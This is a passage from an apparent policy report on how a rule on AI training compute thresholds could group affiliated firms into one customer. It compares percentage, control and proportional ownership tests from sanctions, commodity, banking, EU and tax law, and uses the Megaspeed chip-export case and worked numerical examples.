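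The British register is open to anyone. Since November 2025 people with significant control have had to verify their identity, which makes it harder to register an invented owner but does not confirm that the named person is the real owner. Because the register lists holdings in bands, a provider could be sure that a holder had reached 50 percent only if the holding fell in a band above 50 percent.

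Commercial databases combine registers, company filings and news from many countries. BIS pointed exporters to vendors that already carry out 50 percent analysis for sanctions checks. These services save a provider much work, but they have the same gaps as their sources, as Aminadav and Papaioannou found even for listed firms. They also cover shares much better than voting agreements, so they help more with a percentage test than with a control test.

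The provider depends largely on the customer's own declaration to learn about agreements, vetoes and informal influence, but it can check the declaration against the customer's accounts. The international standard on related parties, IAS 24, requires a company to name its parent and its ultimate controlling party, who may be an individual. This partly fills the gap in IFRS 10 for founders who own several firms personally, because two firms whose accounts name the same controlling person count as one customer. It works only for firms that prepare such accounts and name the right person.

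### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how much these sources can establish. By Bloomberg's count, Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. US authorities began investigating it in late 2024 over possible breaches of chip export controls, and Singapore's police are investigating it under local law. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

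On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not assert in the rule that any diversion took place. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the rule does not state who owns whom among the seven. The rule does list addresses and aliases. Two of the Malaysian firms share all three of their addresses, and the third Malaysian firm has an address next door to one of those.

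*Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026) reports that Singapore's company register lists a company called Swiftdata as Megaspeed's immediate owner, holding all 10 million of its shares. One person is the sole director of both companies. Liang visited Swiftdata's registered address and found an interior design firm, whose co-founder said he had been there for more than four years and knew nothing of either company.

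There is less public evidence about the owners above Swiftdata. Singapore companies must report the people who control them to the government, using a 25 percent threshold, but only the authorities can see that register. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. That is a much weaker claim than a finding that a Chinese company or agency owns Megaspeed.

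Megaspeed has a tie to Alibaba that runs through finance instead of shares. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, is also among the seven firms that BIS listed. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, report from corporate records that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex in June 2024. Apex gets security over them if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. Culper Research, a short seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, made the still unconfirmed allegation in May that Alibaba may have used Apex to pass billions of dollars to Megaspeed for chips.

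A shareholding test covers only equity, which can be a tiny part of a company's funding, as Megaspeed's accounts suggest. At the end of 2023, Megaspeed had assets of $32.9 million and liabilities of $22.9 million, which left about $10 million for its shareholder, Swiftdata. A year later its assets and liabilities were each close to $3 billion, and it had lost $20 million after tax during 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The $10 million was about a third of one percent of the $3 billion, and the year's loss wiped it out unless Swiftdata put in more. Lenders, suppliers or customers paying in advance must have supplied nearly all the rest.

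The control test can take the rest into account, but it would not identify a parent on the known facts, because neither a lender's security nor economic dependence amounts to power under IFRS 10. Alibaba might count as controlling Megaspeed under the British sanctions test if it could have had the company run as it wished, but someone would have to prove that.

The position of Megaspeed's former managing director, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, is also unclear. A company in her name, Huang Le Limited, owned Megaspeed from March to November 2023, and her term as a director also ended that November. But according to 박 (2026), in *메가스피드 "앨리스 황과 현재 무관…우린 합법 사업 하고 있어*, a Korean report of an Associated Press story, Megaspeed has stated that she left on 30 August 2025. By the company's own dates, she had some connection with it for 21 months after she was no longer listed as a director or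 owner. The same report says Singapore's investigators treat her as chief executive, chair and main controlling shareholder, though their investigation is still in progress and no court has ruled on that view.

Accounts of Megaspeed's links to the Chinese state also vary. Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese games company. Cotton (2025), a US senator, called 7Road "government-owned" in a letter to the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* refers to financial backing from the Chinese government. Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, cites corporate records that connect Megaspeed to "historical Chinese state investment". These three descriptions would give different results under a 50 percent test, and a past investment in a former parent would not count at all.

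| Link | Evidence | What is established | Tests that would find the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiftdata and Megaspeed | Share register; same sole director | Full ownership | 25 percent (any holder), 50 percent, control |
| Megaspeed and Speedmatrix | Corporate records | Parent and subsidiary | 25 percent (any holder), 50 percent, control |
| Alibaba and Megaspeed, through Apex | Pledge over Speedmatrix's assets | The pledge, but not the alleged funding | None, on the known terms |
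| Huang Le and Megaspeed after November 2023 | Megaspeed's statement; investigators' view | A connection until August 2025, but not control | Control, if proved; 25 or 50 percent, if she still owned the shares |
| Chinese state and Megaspeed | Past investment in 7Road | No present stake | None, without a present stake or power |

The first two rows omit the people-only version of the 25 percent test because it would need the name of whoever is behind Swiftdata. A bank applying the US rule would ask Megaspeed for that name and could generally rely on the answer. It would also record a manager under the control prong, and the one director on the register would qualify.

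Evidence outside the share register looked odd much earlier. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. It later imported hardware that cost about 800 times as much. A seller could have asked who was paying for the hardware without first establishing who owned the company. According to the same report, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after a change of ownership, which suggests that the change did not prompt a long inquiry.

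The listing also shows the limits of naming firms one at a time. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. BIS listed seven firms, but these include Megaspeed itself, its parent and a firm that belongs to Alibaba, so at most four are Megaspeed subsidiaries. At least three of the subsidiaries in the 2024 accounts are therefore missing from the list, though Megaspeed may have since closed or sold them. The suspended Affiliates Rule would have automatically covered any foreign subsidiary at least half owned by Megaspeed. BIS would still have had to name Apex, because Megaspeed does not own it.

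A stake in one of Megaspeed's reported suppliers shows why the minority-stake warning is useful. Bollwerk's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*, a blog post that relays the short seller's research, says about $4.0 billion of Speedmatrix's imports came from Aivres, an American server company. It describes Aivres as one-third owned, through its parent, by a Chinese state entity on the Entity List. The source is weak and the short seller had an interest in the story, but a one-third stake shows what the 50 percent test misses. If the other shareholders were all tiny, its holder would have an index of 0.5 and would decide half of all votes. The any-holder test would link the two companies, the 50 percent test would not, and the accounting test's result would depend on who else owned shares and how often they voted.

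### Harder to escape, easier to dispute

The objection to the control test is that, although it is hard to evade on paper, its results are easy to dispute. Two competent lawyers can read the same agreement and disagree about control, whereas two people who add up the same share register should get the same total.

In 2023, English judges read the same control test in three different ways. In *Mints v National Bank Trust*, the defendants argued that a Russian bank could not pursue its claim against them because sanctioned people controlled it. Russia's central bank owned nearly all of the bank, and both President Putin and the central bank's governor were under sanctions. The High Court held in January that control through political office did not count. In October the Court of Appeal disagreed, in remarks not needed for its decision, and accepted that on its reading Putin might control every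 company in Russia. The government responded that it did not presume this. In November another High Court judge, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, read the test as covering influence that a person already has, not influence that they could obtain.

Under a compute rule, whenever a developer depended heavily on one supplier, the regulator would have to decide whether the supplier controlled it. This is a smaller version of deciding whether a president controls a country's companies. Anyone trying to predict the decision would have to guess which of these judges the regulator agreed with. Companies would pay lawyers to argue over close cases, and large companies can afford more lawyers than a regulator can.

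Delay is the more serious part of the objection. OFAC took 296 days to settle the terms on which En+ could leave its list, and a developer that trained one model every 35 days could finish eight in that time. But the restrictions on En+ stayed in force while it negotiated, so the delay hurt the company and gave it a strong reason to offer OFAC good terms. If the companies had been free of restrictions until OFAC proved control, Deripaska would have had a reason to prolong the dispute.

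A control test is slow to apply, but the delay helps an evader only if firms count as separate customers while the dispute continues. In that case, a training run will usually finish before the regulator can win. If firms with strong signs of common control instead count as one customer until they show otherwise, a long dispute gains them nothing and adds paperwork.

Percentage tests also cause disputes, for example over options, convertible notes and funds with the same adviser. These disputes are narrower, and a regulator can settle many of them in advance with a definition.

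### Ranking the tests

The tests have a fairly clear order in how well they hold up against owners who restructure openly. Accounting control is first, because its result changes only when someone else gets real power over the firm. The any-holder version of the 25 percent test is second, because an owner of ordinary shares has to give up most of its influence to get below 25 percent, although a founder with special voting shares does not. The 50 percent test is third, because selling a few shares can be enough to escape it. The people-only version of the 25 percent test is last, because a family can escape it without giving up anything and it never covered corporate groups with no large individual shareholder.

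The any-holder version is hard to avoid because it counts many stakes that give no control, such as Microsoft's in OpenAI. Regulators want more from a test than resistance to avoidance. A test that linked every firm to every other would be impossible to escape, but it would treat them all as one customer.

Counting votes instead of shares would make both percentage tests better at catching founders whose shares carry extra votes. The tests would still rank in the same order, because a 49 percent block of ordinary shares has 49 percent of the votes.

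The tests have no similar ranking against hidden owners. In a case like Megaspeed's, each test that starts from public records reaches Swiftdata and one director. Getting further depends on who can demand documents and what happens to a customer that refuses. A regulator that could see loan agreements and shareholder contracts, and penalize false answers, would get the most from the control test, which can use everything the regulator finds. A provider that has only a signed form gets less from the control test than from a percentage test, because it can check a declared shareholding against a register or a database but has no way to check a statement that no agreement exists. The people-only test, the weakest against open restructuring, is of some use here because it requires the customer to name an individual whom investigators can question.

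The control test therefore ranks first only if the regulator can compel answers and, by default, counts firms as one customer when control is in doubt. If either condition is missing, the any-holder test is probably harder to escape in practice. If both are missing, a developer could deny control whenever asked and finish its training run while the regulator looked for evidence.

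## Rules that combine a percentage with a test of control

Some rules use a percentage to decide which firms to examine, then a test of control or dependence to decide which to count together. A provider can check a percentage easily, and the control test catches owners who arrange their shares to avoid the percentage threshold. Regulators use versions of this design for commodity trading, bank lending, support for small firms and clean energy tax credits.

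### Commodity trading

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many speculative contracts one trader may hold in a commodity such as wheat, to keep heavy speculation from distorting prices. A trader could get around the limit by spreading contracts among several companies, much as an AI developer could split its compute purchases among affiliates.

Under section 150.4 of the CFTC's regulations (eCFR), a trader must count, along with its own contracts, those in every account whose trading it controls or in which it holds 10 percent or more. People who act together under an express or implied agreement count as one trader. But a trader that owns 10 percent or more of a company need not count the company's contracts if the two trade independently. To qualify, neither may know the other's trading decisions, and they must have separately developed trading systems, separate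 premises and written procedures that keep each from seeing the other's trades. They also may not share employees who control trading, or risk systems that would pass one firm's strategy to the other's traders.

To claim the exemption, the owner files a notice in which a senior officer certifies that the firms meet these conditions. The notice takes effect on filing. The CFTC can demand evidence later and, after hearing the owner's response, withdraw the exemption. Anyone who holds or controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must count them together despite any exemption.

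CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), which explains the rule, describes a stricter draft under which majority owners would have had to apply for an exemption and wait for a decision. Those that consolidated the company in their accounts could not have applied at all. The CFTC dropped these requirements, so even a sole owner can now claim the exemption by filing a notice. It reasoned that prices are harmed when one person controls the trading, and that some parent companies do not control their subsidiaries' trading. Senator Carl Levin wanted no such exemptions. If there were any, he wanted them limited to stakes of up to 25 percent and to begin only after the CFTC had reviewed the facts.

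Several trading firms and associations wanted the threshold at 25 or 50 percent instead of 10, and one warned of "false positives", owners who would have to file although they had no control. The CFTC replied that filing a notice is a small burden and helps it monitor the exemptions. It also said that without a percentage threshold, it would have to assess control separately for every trader in the market.

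The notices have hardly been tested in practice. On 6 February 2017, eight days before the rule took effect, CFTC staff announced that they would temporarily not enforce the filing duty. According to CFTC's *Extension of No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* (2022), owners have since August 2017 had to file only if the CFTC or an exchange asks, and then within five business days. Staff also stopped applying the override for identical strategies unless a trader is wilfully evading the limits. According to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025), the latest extension lasts until a new rule replaces these duties. CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) calls the agency's own estimates of the filing burden "hypothetical" because firms do not submit the reports.

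Three industry associations, FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG, asked for the extension in *No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2025). They wrote that full filing would add substantial costs with "no discernible benefit" to the CFTC. Their members would have paid those costs, so this is not neutral evidence. Filing on request is easier to defend in futures markets than it would be for compute, because the CFTC receives daily reports of large traders' positions and can use them to decide whom to ask. A compute regulator would have no such data unless providers supplied it.

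### Bank lending

US banks generally may not lend more than 15 percent of their capital to one borrower, with a further allowance for well-secured loans. The rules for combining borrowers, in eCFR's *Lending Limits*, presume control when someone holds at least 25 percent of any class of a company's voting shares. Control leads to the loans being combined only if the borrowers also depend on each other financially. The rules treat them as dependent if at least half of one borrower's annual receipts or spending comes from dealings with the other.

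The words "any class" would change the result for Firm D. P has only 16 percent of D's votes, but it owns 30 of the 90 shares that carry one vote each, or 33 percent of that class, so the rule would presume that P controls D. If D also spent most of its money on chips and engineers from P, the two would count as one borrower, and nobody would have to read the agreement that lets P direct D's training.

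Other grounds for combining loans don't depend on ownership. If a borrower passes the money to someone else, the loan counts toward that person too, unless the money was payment for goods or services in a genuine arm's-length deal. A compute rule could work the same way. If A rents chips and D's model trains on them, the operations would count toward D, whoever owns A. The banking regulator can also combine borrowers based on the facts of a particular case.

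A wholly owned subsidiary that is financially self-sufficient can therefore borrow separately from its parent. To limit how far a group can exploit this, the rule caps a bank's total lending to a company and all its majority-owned subsidiaries at half of the bank's capital. Applying this cap requires only evidence of shareholdings.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's 2014 international standard on large exposures is broader. It counts two borrowers as one if one controls the other or if one's financial trouble would probably spread to the other. Banks must look for such dependence only where their exposure to a borrower exceeds 5 percent of their core capital, and a bank can try to show its supervisor that the dependent firm would survive the other's trouble.

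Banks have good reason to group borrowers by economic dependence, because they lose money on both loans if one borrower's failure brings down the other. Economic dependence would work badly as the only test in a compute rule, because a cloud company's failure could ruin a developer that rents all its chips there, even if the cloud company had never had a say in what the developer trained.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well banks apply these tests, because supervisors' reviews of individual loans are confidential. If two borrowers merge or become a common enterprise after a bank has lent to them, the loans count as "nonconforming" rather than as a violation. A compute provider would need the same protection when one customer buys another during a contract.

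### Proportional counting for small firms

The EU gives small and medium-sized firms lighter rules and easier access to grants. To qualify, a firm must have fewer than 250 staff and stay below a limit on its turnover or balance sheet. The European Commission's *Definition of micro, small and medium-sized enterprises* (2003) sets out how a firm must add other firms' figures to its own.

If one firm holds less than 25 percent of another's capital and votes, neither adds the other's figures to its own. If it holds from 25 percent up to and including 50 percent of either, the two are "partners", and each adds a percentage of the other's figures equal to the stake in capital or votes, whichever is greater. If it holds more than half of the votes, the firms are "linked", and each adds all of the other's figures. They are also linked, whatever the percentage, if one can appoint most of the other's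 board or has a contractual right to exercise a dominant influence over it.

The proportional method awkwardly leaves P's group just under the 10^26-operation threshold. A, B and C count in full, for 9 × 10^25 operations, and D adds 0.30 × 3 × 10^25 = 0.9 × 10^25, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25. The agreement on D's training might count as a right to dominant influence, which would bring D in fully and raise the total to 1.2 × 10^26, but only if someone disclosed the agreement.

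Some investors, including venture capital companies, universities and institutional investors, can hold 25 percent or more of a firm without becoming its partners, provided they are not linked to it. The Commission made this exception to encourage them to finance small firms. The definition presumes that they have no dominant influence if they stay out of management. A firm with scattered shareholders may declare in good faith that nobody owns a quarter of it, and the authorities can check the declaration.

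People can link firms too, if the firms work in the same or adjacent markets. In *HaTeFo* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that people who act jointly can link two firms even if those people have no contract with each other and don't intend to get around the definition. In the earlier example, the siblings who each own a fifth of two developers could therefore count as one owner.

The method has been in use for more than twenty years, and newer laws rely on it. According to Prighter's *Recital 5*, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, applies it in full. The method's long use is good evidence that firms can do the arithmetic. It is weaker evidence of how well the method would work against a developer avoiding oversight, since a firm that gets its size wrong usually stands to gain or lose a subsidy or an exemption.

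### Separate lines for owners and lenders

For tax years beginning after 4 July 2025, American companies lose several clean-energy tax credits if they are "foreign-influenced", according to Bracewell (2026), a law firm. Section 7701(a)(51) of the Internal Revenue Code defines the term by a company's links to "specified foreign entities", which are mainly companies with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A privately held company is foreign-influenced if one such entity owns at least 25 percent of it, if several together own at least 40 percent, or if they have supplied at least 15 percent of its debt. It is also foreign-influenced if one of them can directly appoint a director or senior officer, or has effective control of its project through a contract.

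This rule adds up stakes and debts, not the companies' own output, so it would need a counting rule before it could set a compute tier. Its 40 percent threshold works only because the statute, like sanctions lists, defines whose stakes to add. A company over one of the ownership or debt thresholds loses the credit even if it shows that the investor has no say in its business.

The rule's fixed lines have not yet made it predictable. The government's February 2026 guidance did not address the ownership and debt lines, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *IRS Releases Guidance on Use of Foreign Equipment in Clean Energy Projects* (2026). Law360's *Parsing Clarifications on Foreign Entity Rules for Tax Credits* reports that listed companies were asking whether they could sell bonds worldwide without accidentally becoming foreign-influenced. In June 2026 Peter Rogers of Bracewell said the debt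 rule had caused "a lot of uncertainty", mostly about which documents would prove that a borrower was under the line. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) wrote that the lack of guidance had held back investment.

A debt threshold would be new to compute rules. It might help in cases like Megaspeed, whose shareholder had supplied only a tiny part of its funding. But it could also link Anthropic to Broadcom, which helps finance Anthropic but doesn't choose its models. Debt between two firms therefore justifies asking about their relationship, but it is weak grounds for counting them as one customer.

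### One developer under several methods

Suppose a developer, R, uses 6 × 10^25 operations a year. It owns 30 percent of S, which uses 8 × 10^25, and 60 percent of T, which uses 3 × 10^25. Every share carries one vote. The EU method counts T in full and S in proportion, so R's total is

6 × 10^25 + 0.30 × 8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.14 × 10^26

The table compares this with the other methods. Its last three rows apply the commodity rule to compute, and "exempt" means that the firm has shown its independence.

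| Counting method | Operations added for S | Operations added for T | R's total | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full from 25 percent | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | Yes |
| In full from 50 percent | 0 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| EU small-firm method | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.14 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Accounting control, if R controls S | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | Yes |
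| Accounting control, if R does not control S | 0 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Commodity rule, neither exempt | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Commodity rule, S exempt | 0 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Commodity rule, S and T exempt | 0 | 0 | 6 × 10^25 | No |

Whether the full check applies depends on whether R controls S. If S's other shareholders are small and seldom vote, R can use its 30 percent stake to win any vote with turnout below 60 percent, and it may well control S. If a founder owns the other 70 percent, R almost certainly doesn't control S.

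Proportional counting gives 1.14 × 10^26 operations, which is between the two figures but isn't the compute that R directs in either case. R directs 1.7 × 10^26 operations if it can tell S what to train, and 9 × 10^25 if it can't. This method makes sense for estimating a firm's economic size, because R has a claim on 30 percent of S's profits, but no firm directs 30 percent of a training run.

Averaging would also give developers a way to reduce their totals. If R used 7 × 10^25 operations itself and directed another 9 × 10^25 through a firm in which it held 30 percent, its total would be 1.6 × 10^26. The EU method would count only 7 × 10^25 + 2.7 × 10^25 = 9.7 × 10^25, unless a regulator found the arrangement that gave R its influence over the firm.

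The method also raises the investee's total. S would have to add 30 percent of the 9 × 10^25 operations that R and T use together, bringing its total to 1.07 × 10^26. S would then face the full check because of who bought its shares, even if R had no influence over S.

### A presumption that firms can rebut

The commodity rule's structure suits compute better than averaging does. Two firms linked by ownership above a low threshold would be presumed to count as one customer, but a firm could rebut this by showing that it directs its own training. The firm, rather than the regulator, would have to supply the evidence about control.

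The threshold could be met when a person or company holds 10 percent of a firm's shares or votes, whichever percentage is greater. A threshold that low would by itself group many unrelated firms together, but each error would last only until the firm rebutted the presumption. A 25 percent threshold would miss Musk's stake of about a fifth in Tesla. The right to appoint directors and a shared chief executive should also trigger the presumption, because a body can direct a firm without owning any of it. Options and convertible notes should count toward the 10 percent, although the CFTC leaves options out.

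To rebut the presumption, a firm would show that its own managers or board decide what to train, how much compute to use and when to release the model, and that the investor cannot approve or veto those decisions. No one could make these decisions at both firms. The investor could not supply the staff who run the training, and the firms could share unreleased weights only on terms they would offer an unrelated firm. A senior officer would sign a statement of these facts and attach the shareholder agreement and any contract with the investor for staff or compute.

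The compute conditions should not copy the commodity conditions word for word. Those forbid each firm to know about the other's trading, but an investor with a board seat will normally hear about a developer's training plans. Because an investor can hear about a plan without choosing it, the compute conditions should cover decisions and allow ordinary reports to the board.

The CFTC lets even a sole owner claim that the firm it owns operates independently, but a compute rule probably should not. A majority owner that doesn't interfere with a laboratory during training can still replace its managers afterwards and take the finished weights. The rule would therefore treat a majority stake as conclusive proof of affiliation, as the accounting test did when nothing stopped the owner from using its votes.

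A version of the CFTC's override would deal with relays, in which one firm continues training another's unreleased model. It would count all the operations spent on that model together, regardless of who owned the firms. The four subsidiaries that pass weights from A to B to C to D would then reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations even if they had hidden their parent. The override should exclude openly published models, because thousands of unconnected firms adapt those.

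In the example, R's total would start at 1.7 × 10^26 and R would face the full check. If S then showed that its founder's team chose its models, the total would fall to 9 × 10^25. If R's head of research approved S's training runs, however, S could not honestly sign the statement, and the total would stay at 1.7 × 10^26. T would count toward the total in both cases. Firm D could not rebut the presumption either, because its agreement with P gives P the decisions.

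### Objections and replies

Providers would have to collect the ownership declarations, and they objected strongly to a similar duty in 2024. But the duty could begin at the 10^25 operations suggested earlier for ownership questions, and providers would only have to pass the declarations to the regulator. A firm can have at most ten shareholders with 10 percent or more, and most of them will have no other connection to AI. To reduce the work further, the rule could follow the EU's limit on links through people and apply the presumption only to investors that buy compute themselves or have a link to another large compute customer. A pension fund whose only connection to AI is a 12 percent stake in one developer would then not trigger the presumption.

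A compute regulator would still face a real cost, because it would have to build its own ownership records. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* announces a final rule that makes the exemption for American companies permanent, and the government will delete what US persons had reported. Commodity notices give no reliable idea of the cost, since the CFTC has never collected them routinely.

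Investors might avoid developers if a 10 percent stake brought regulatory trouble, and the clean-energy credits show that this can happen. But companies claiming those credits risk losing them altogether, and for one credit the government can reclaim money for ten years if a payment later gives a listed foreign entity effective control. Here, a large customer would only face a closer check. A developer could also file its statement before closing a funding round, so that the investor knows the answer before paying. The rule is meant to inconvenience strategic investors that want a say in training.

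The EU exempts venture capital funds from proportional counting. Copying this exemption for compute might reassure investors, but it would be risky because a fund that owns 30 percent of each of two developers could direct both. A passive fund can already rebut the presumption of control by showing that it does not direct the developers.

Predictability is a harder problem, because two firms that each have a 30 percent shareholder could end up in different tiers. In the CFTC's consultation, the campaign group Occupy the SEC warned that case-by-case exemptions would produce inconsistent results that firms could attack in court as arbitrary. The starting point would at least be predictable, since anyone with the share register could work it out. The regulator could publish its decisions with the names removed, so that firms could see which vetoes and staffing agreements had counted against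 others. Experience with the clean-energy credits suggests also publishing the list of acceptable documents before the rule starts.

Some firms would still be surprised by the result, but they could avoid most of that risk by giving up the disputed veto or accepting the full check.

The regulator should settle disputes rather than the provider, which may own part of the customer, compete with it or want the sale. Occupy the SEC also objected that notices that take effect on filing let firms decide their own cases. A compute rule could count the firms together until the regulator accepted their notice, so that a developer could not finish a training run before anyone read it. If the regulator had not decided within perhaps 30 days, the exemption would take effect provisionally. Large compute contracts take time to negotiate, so an independent firm that filed early would seldom have to wait.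 Before withdrawing an exemption, the regulator would have to give its reasons and hear the firm, as the CFTC must.

Giving the decision to a regulator would also spare R and S from sharing information about their compute, which antitrust law may restrict if they are competitors. The commodity rule exempts an owner from adding up positions when sharing the figures might break the law, provided the owner files a legal memorandum explaining why. A regulator that received each firm's total directly from the providers could add up the totals and tell each provider only which tier applied.
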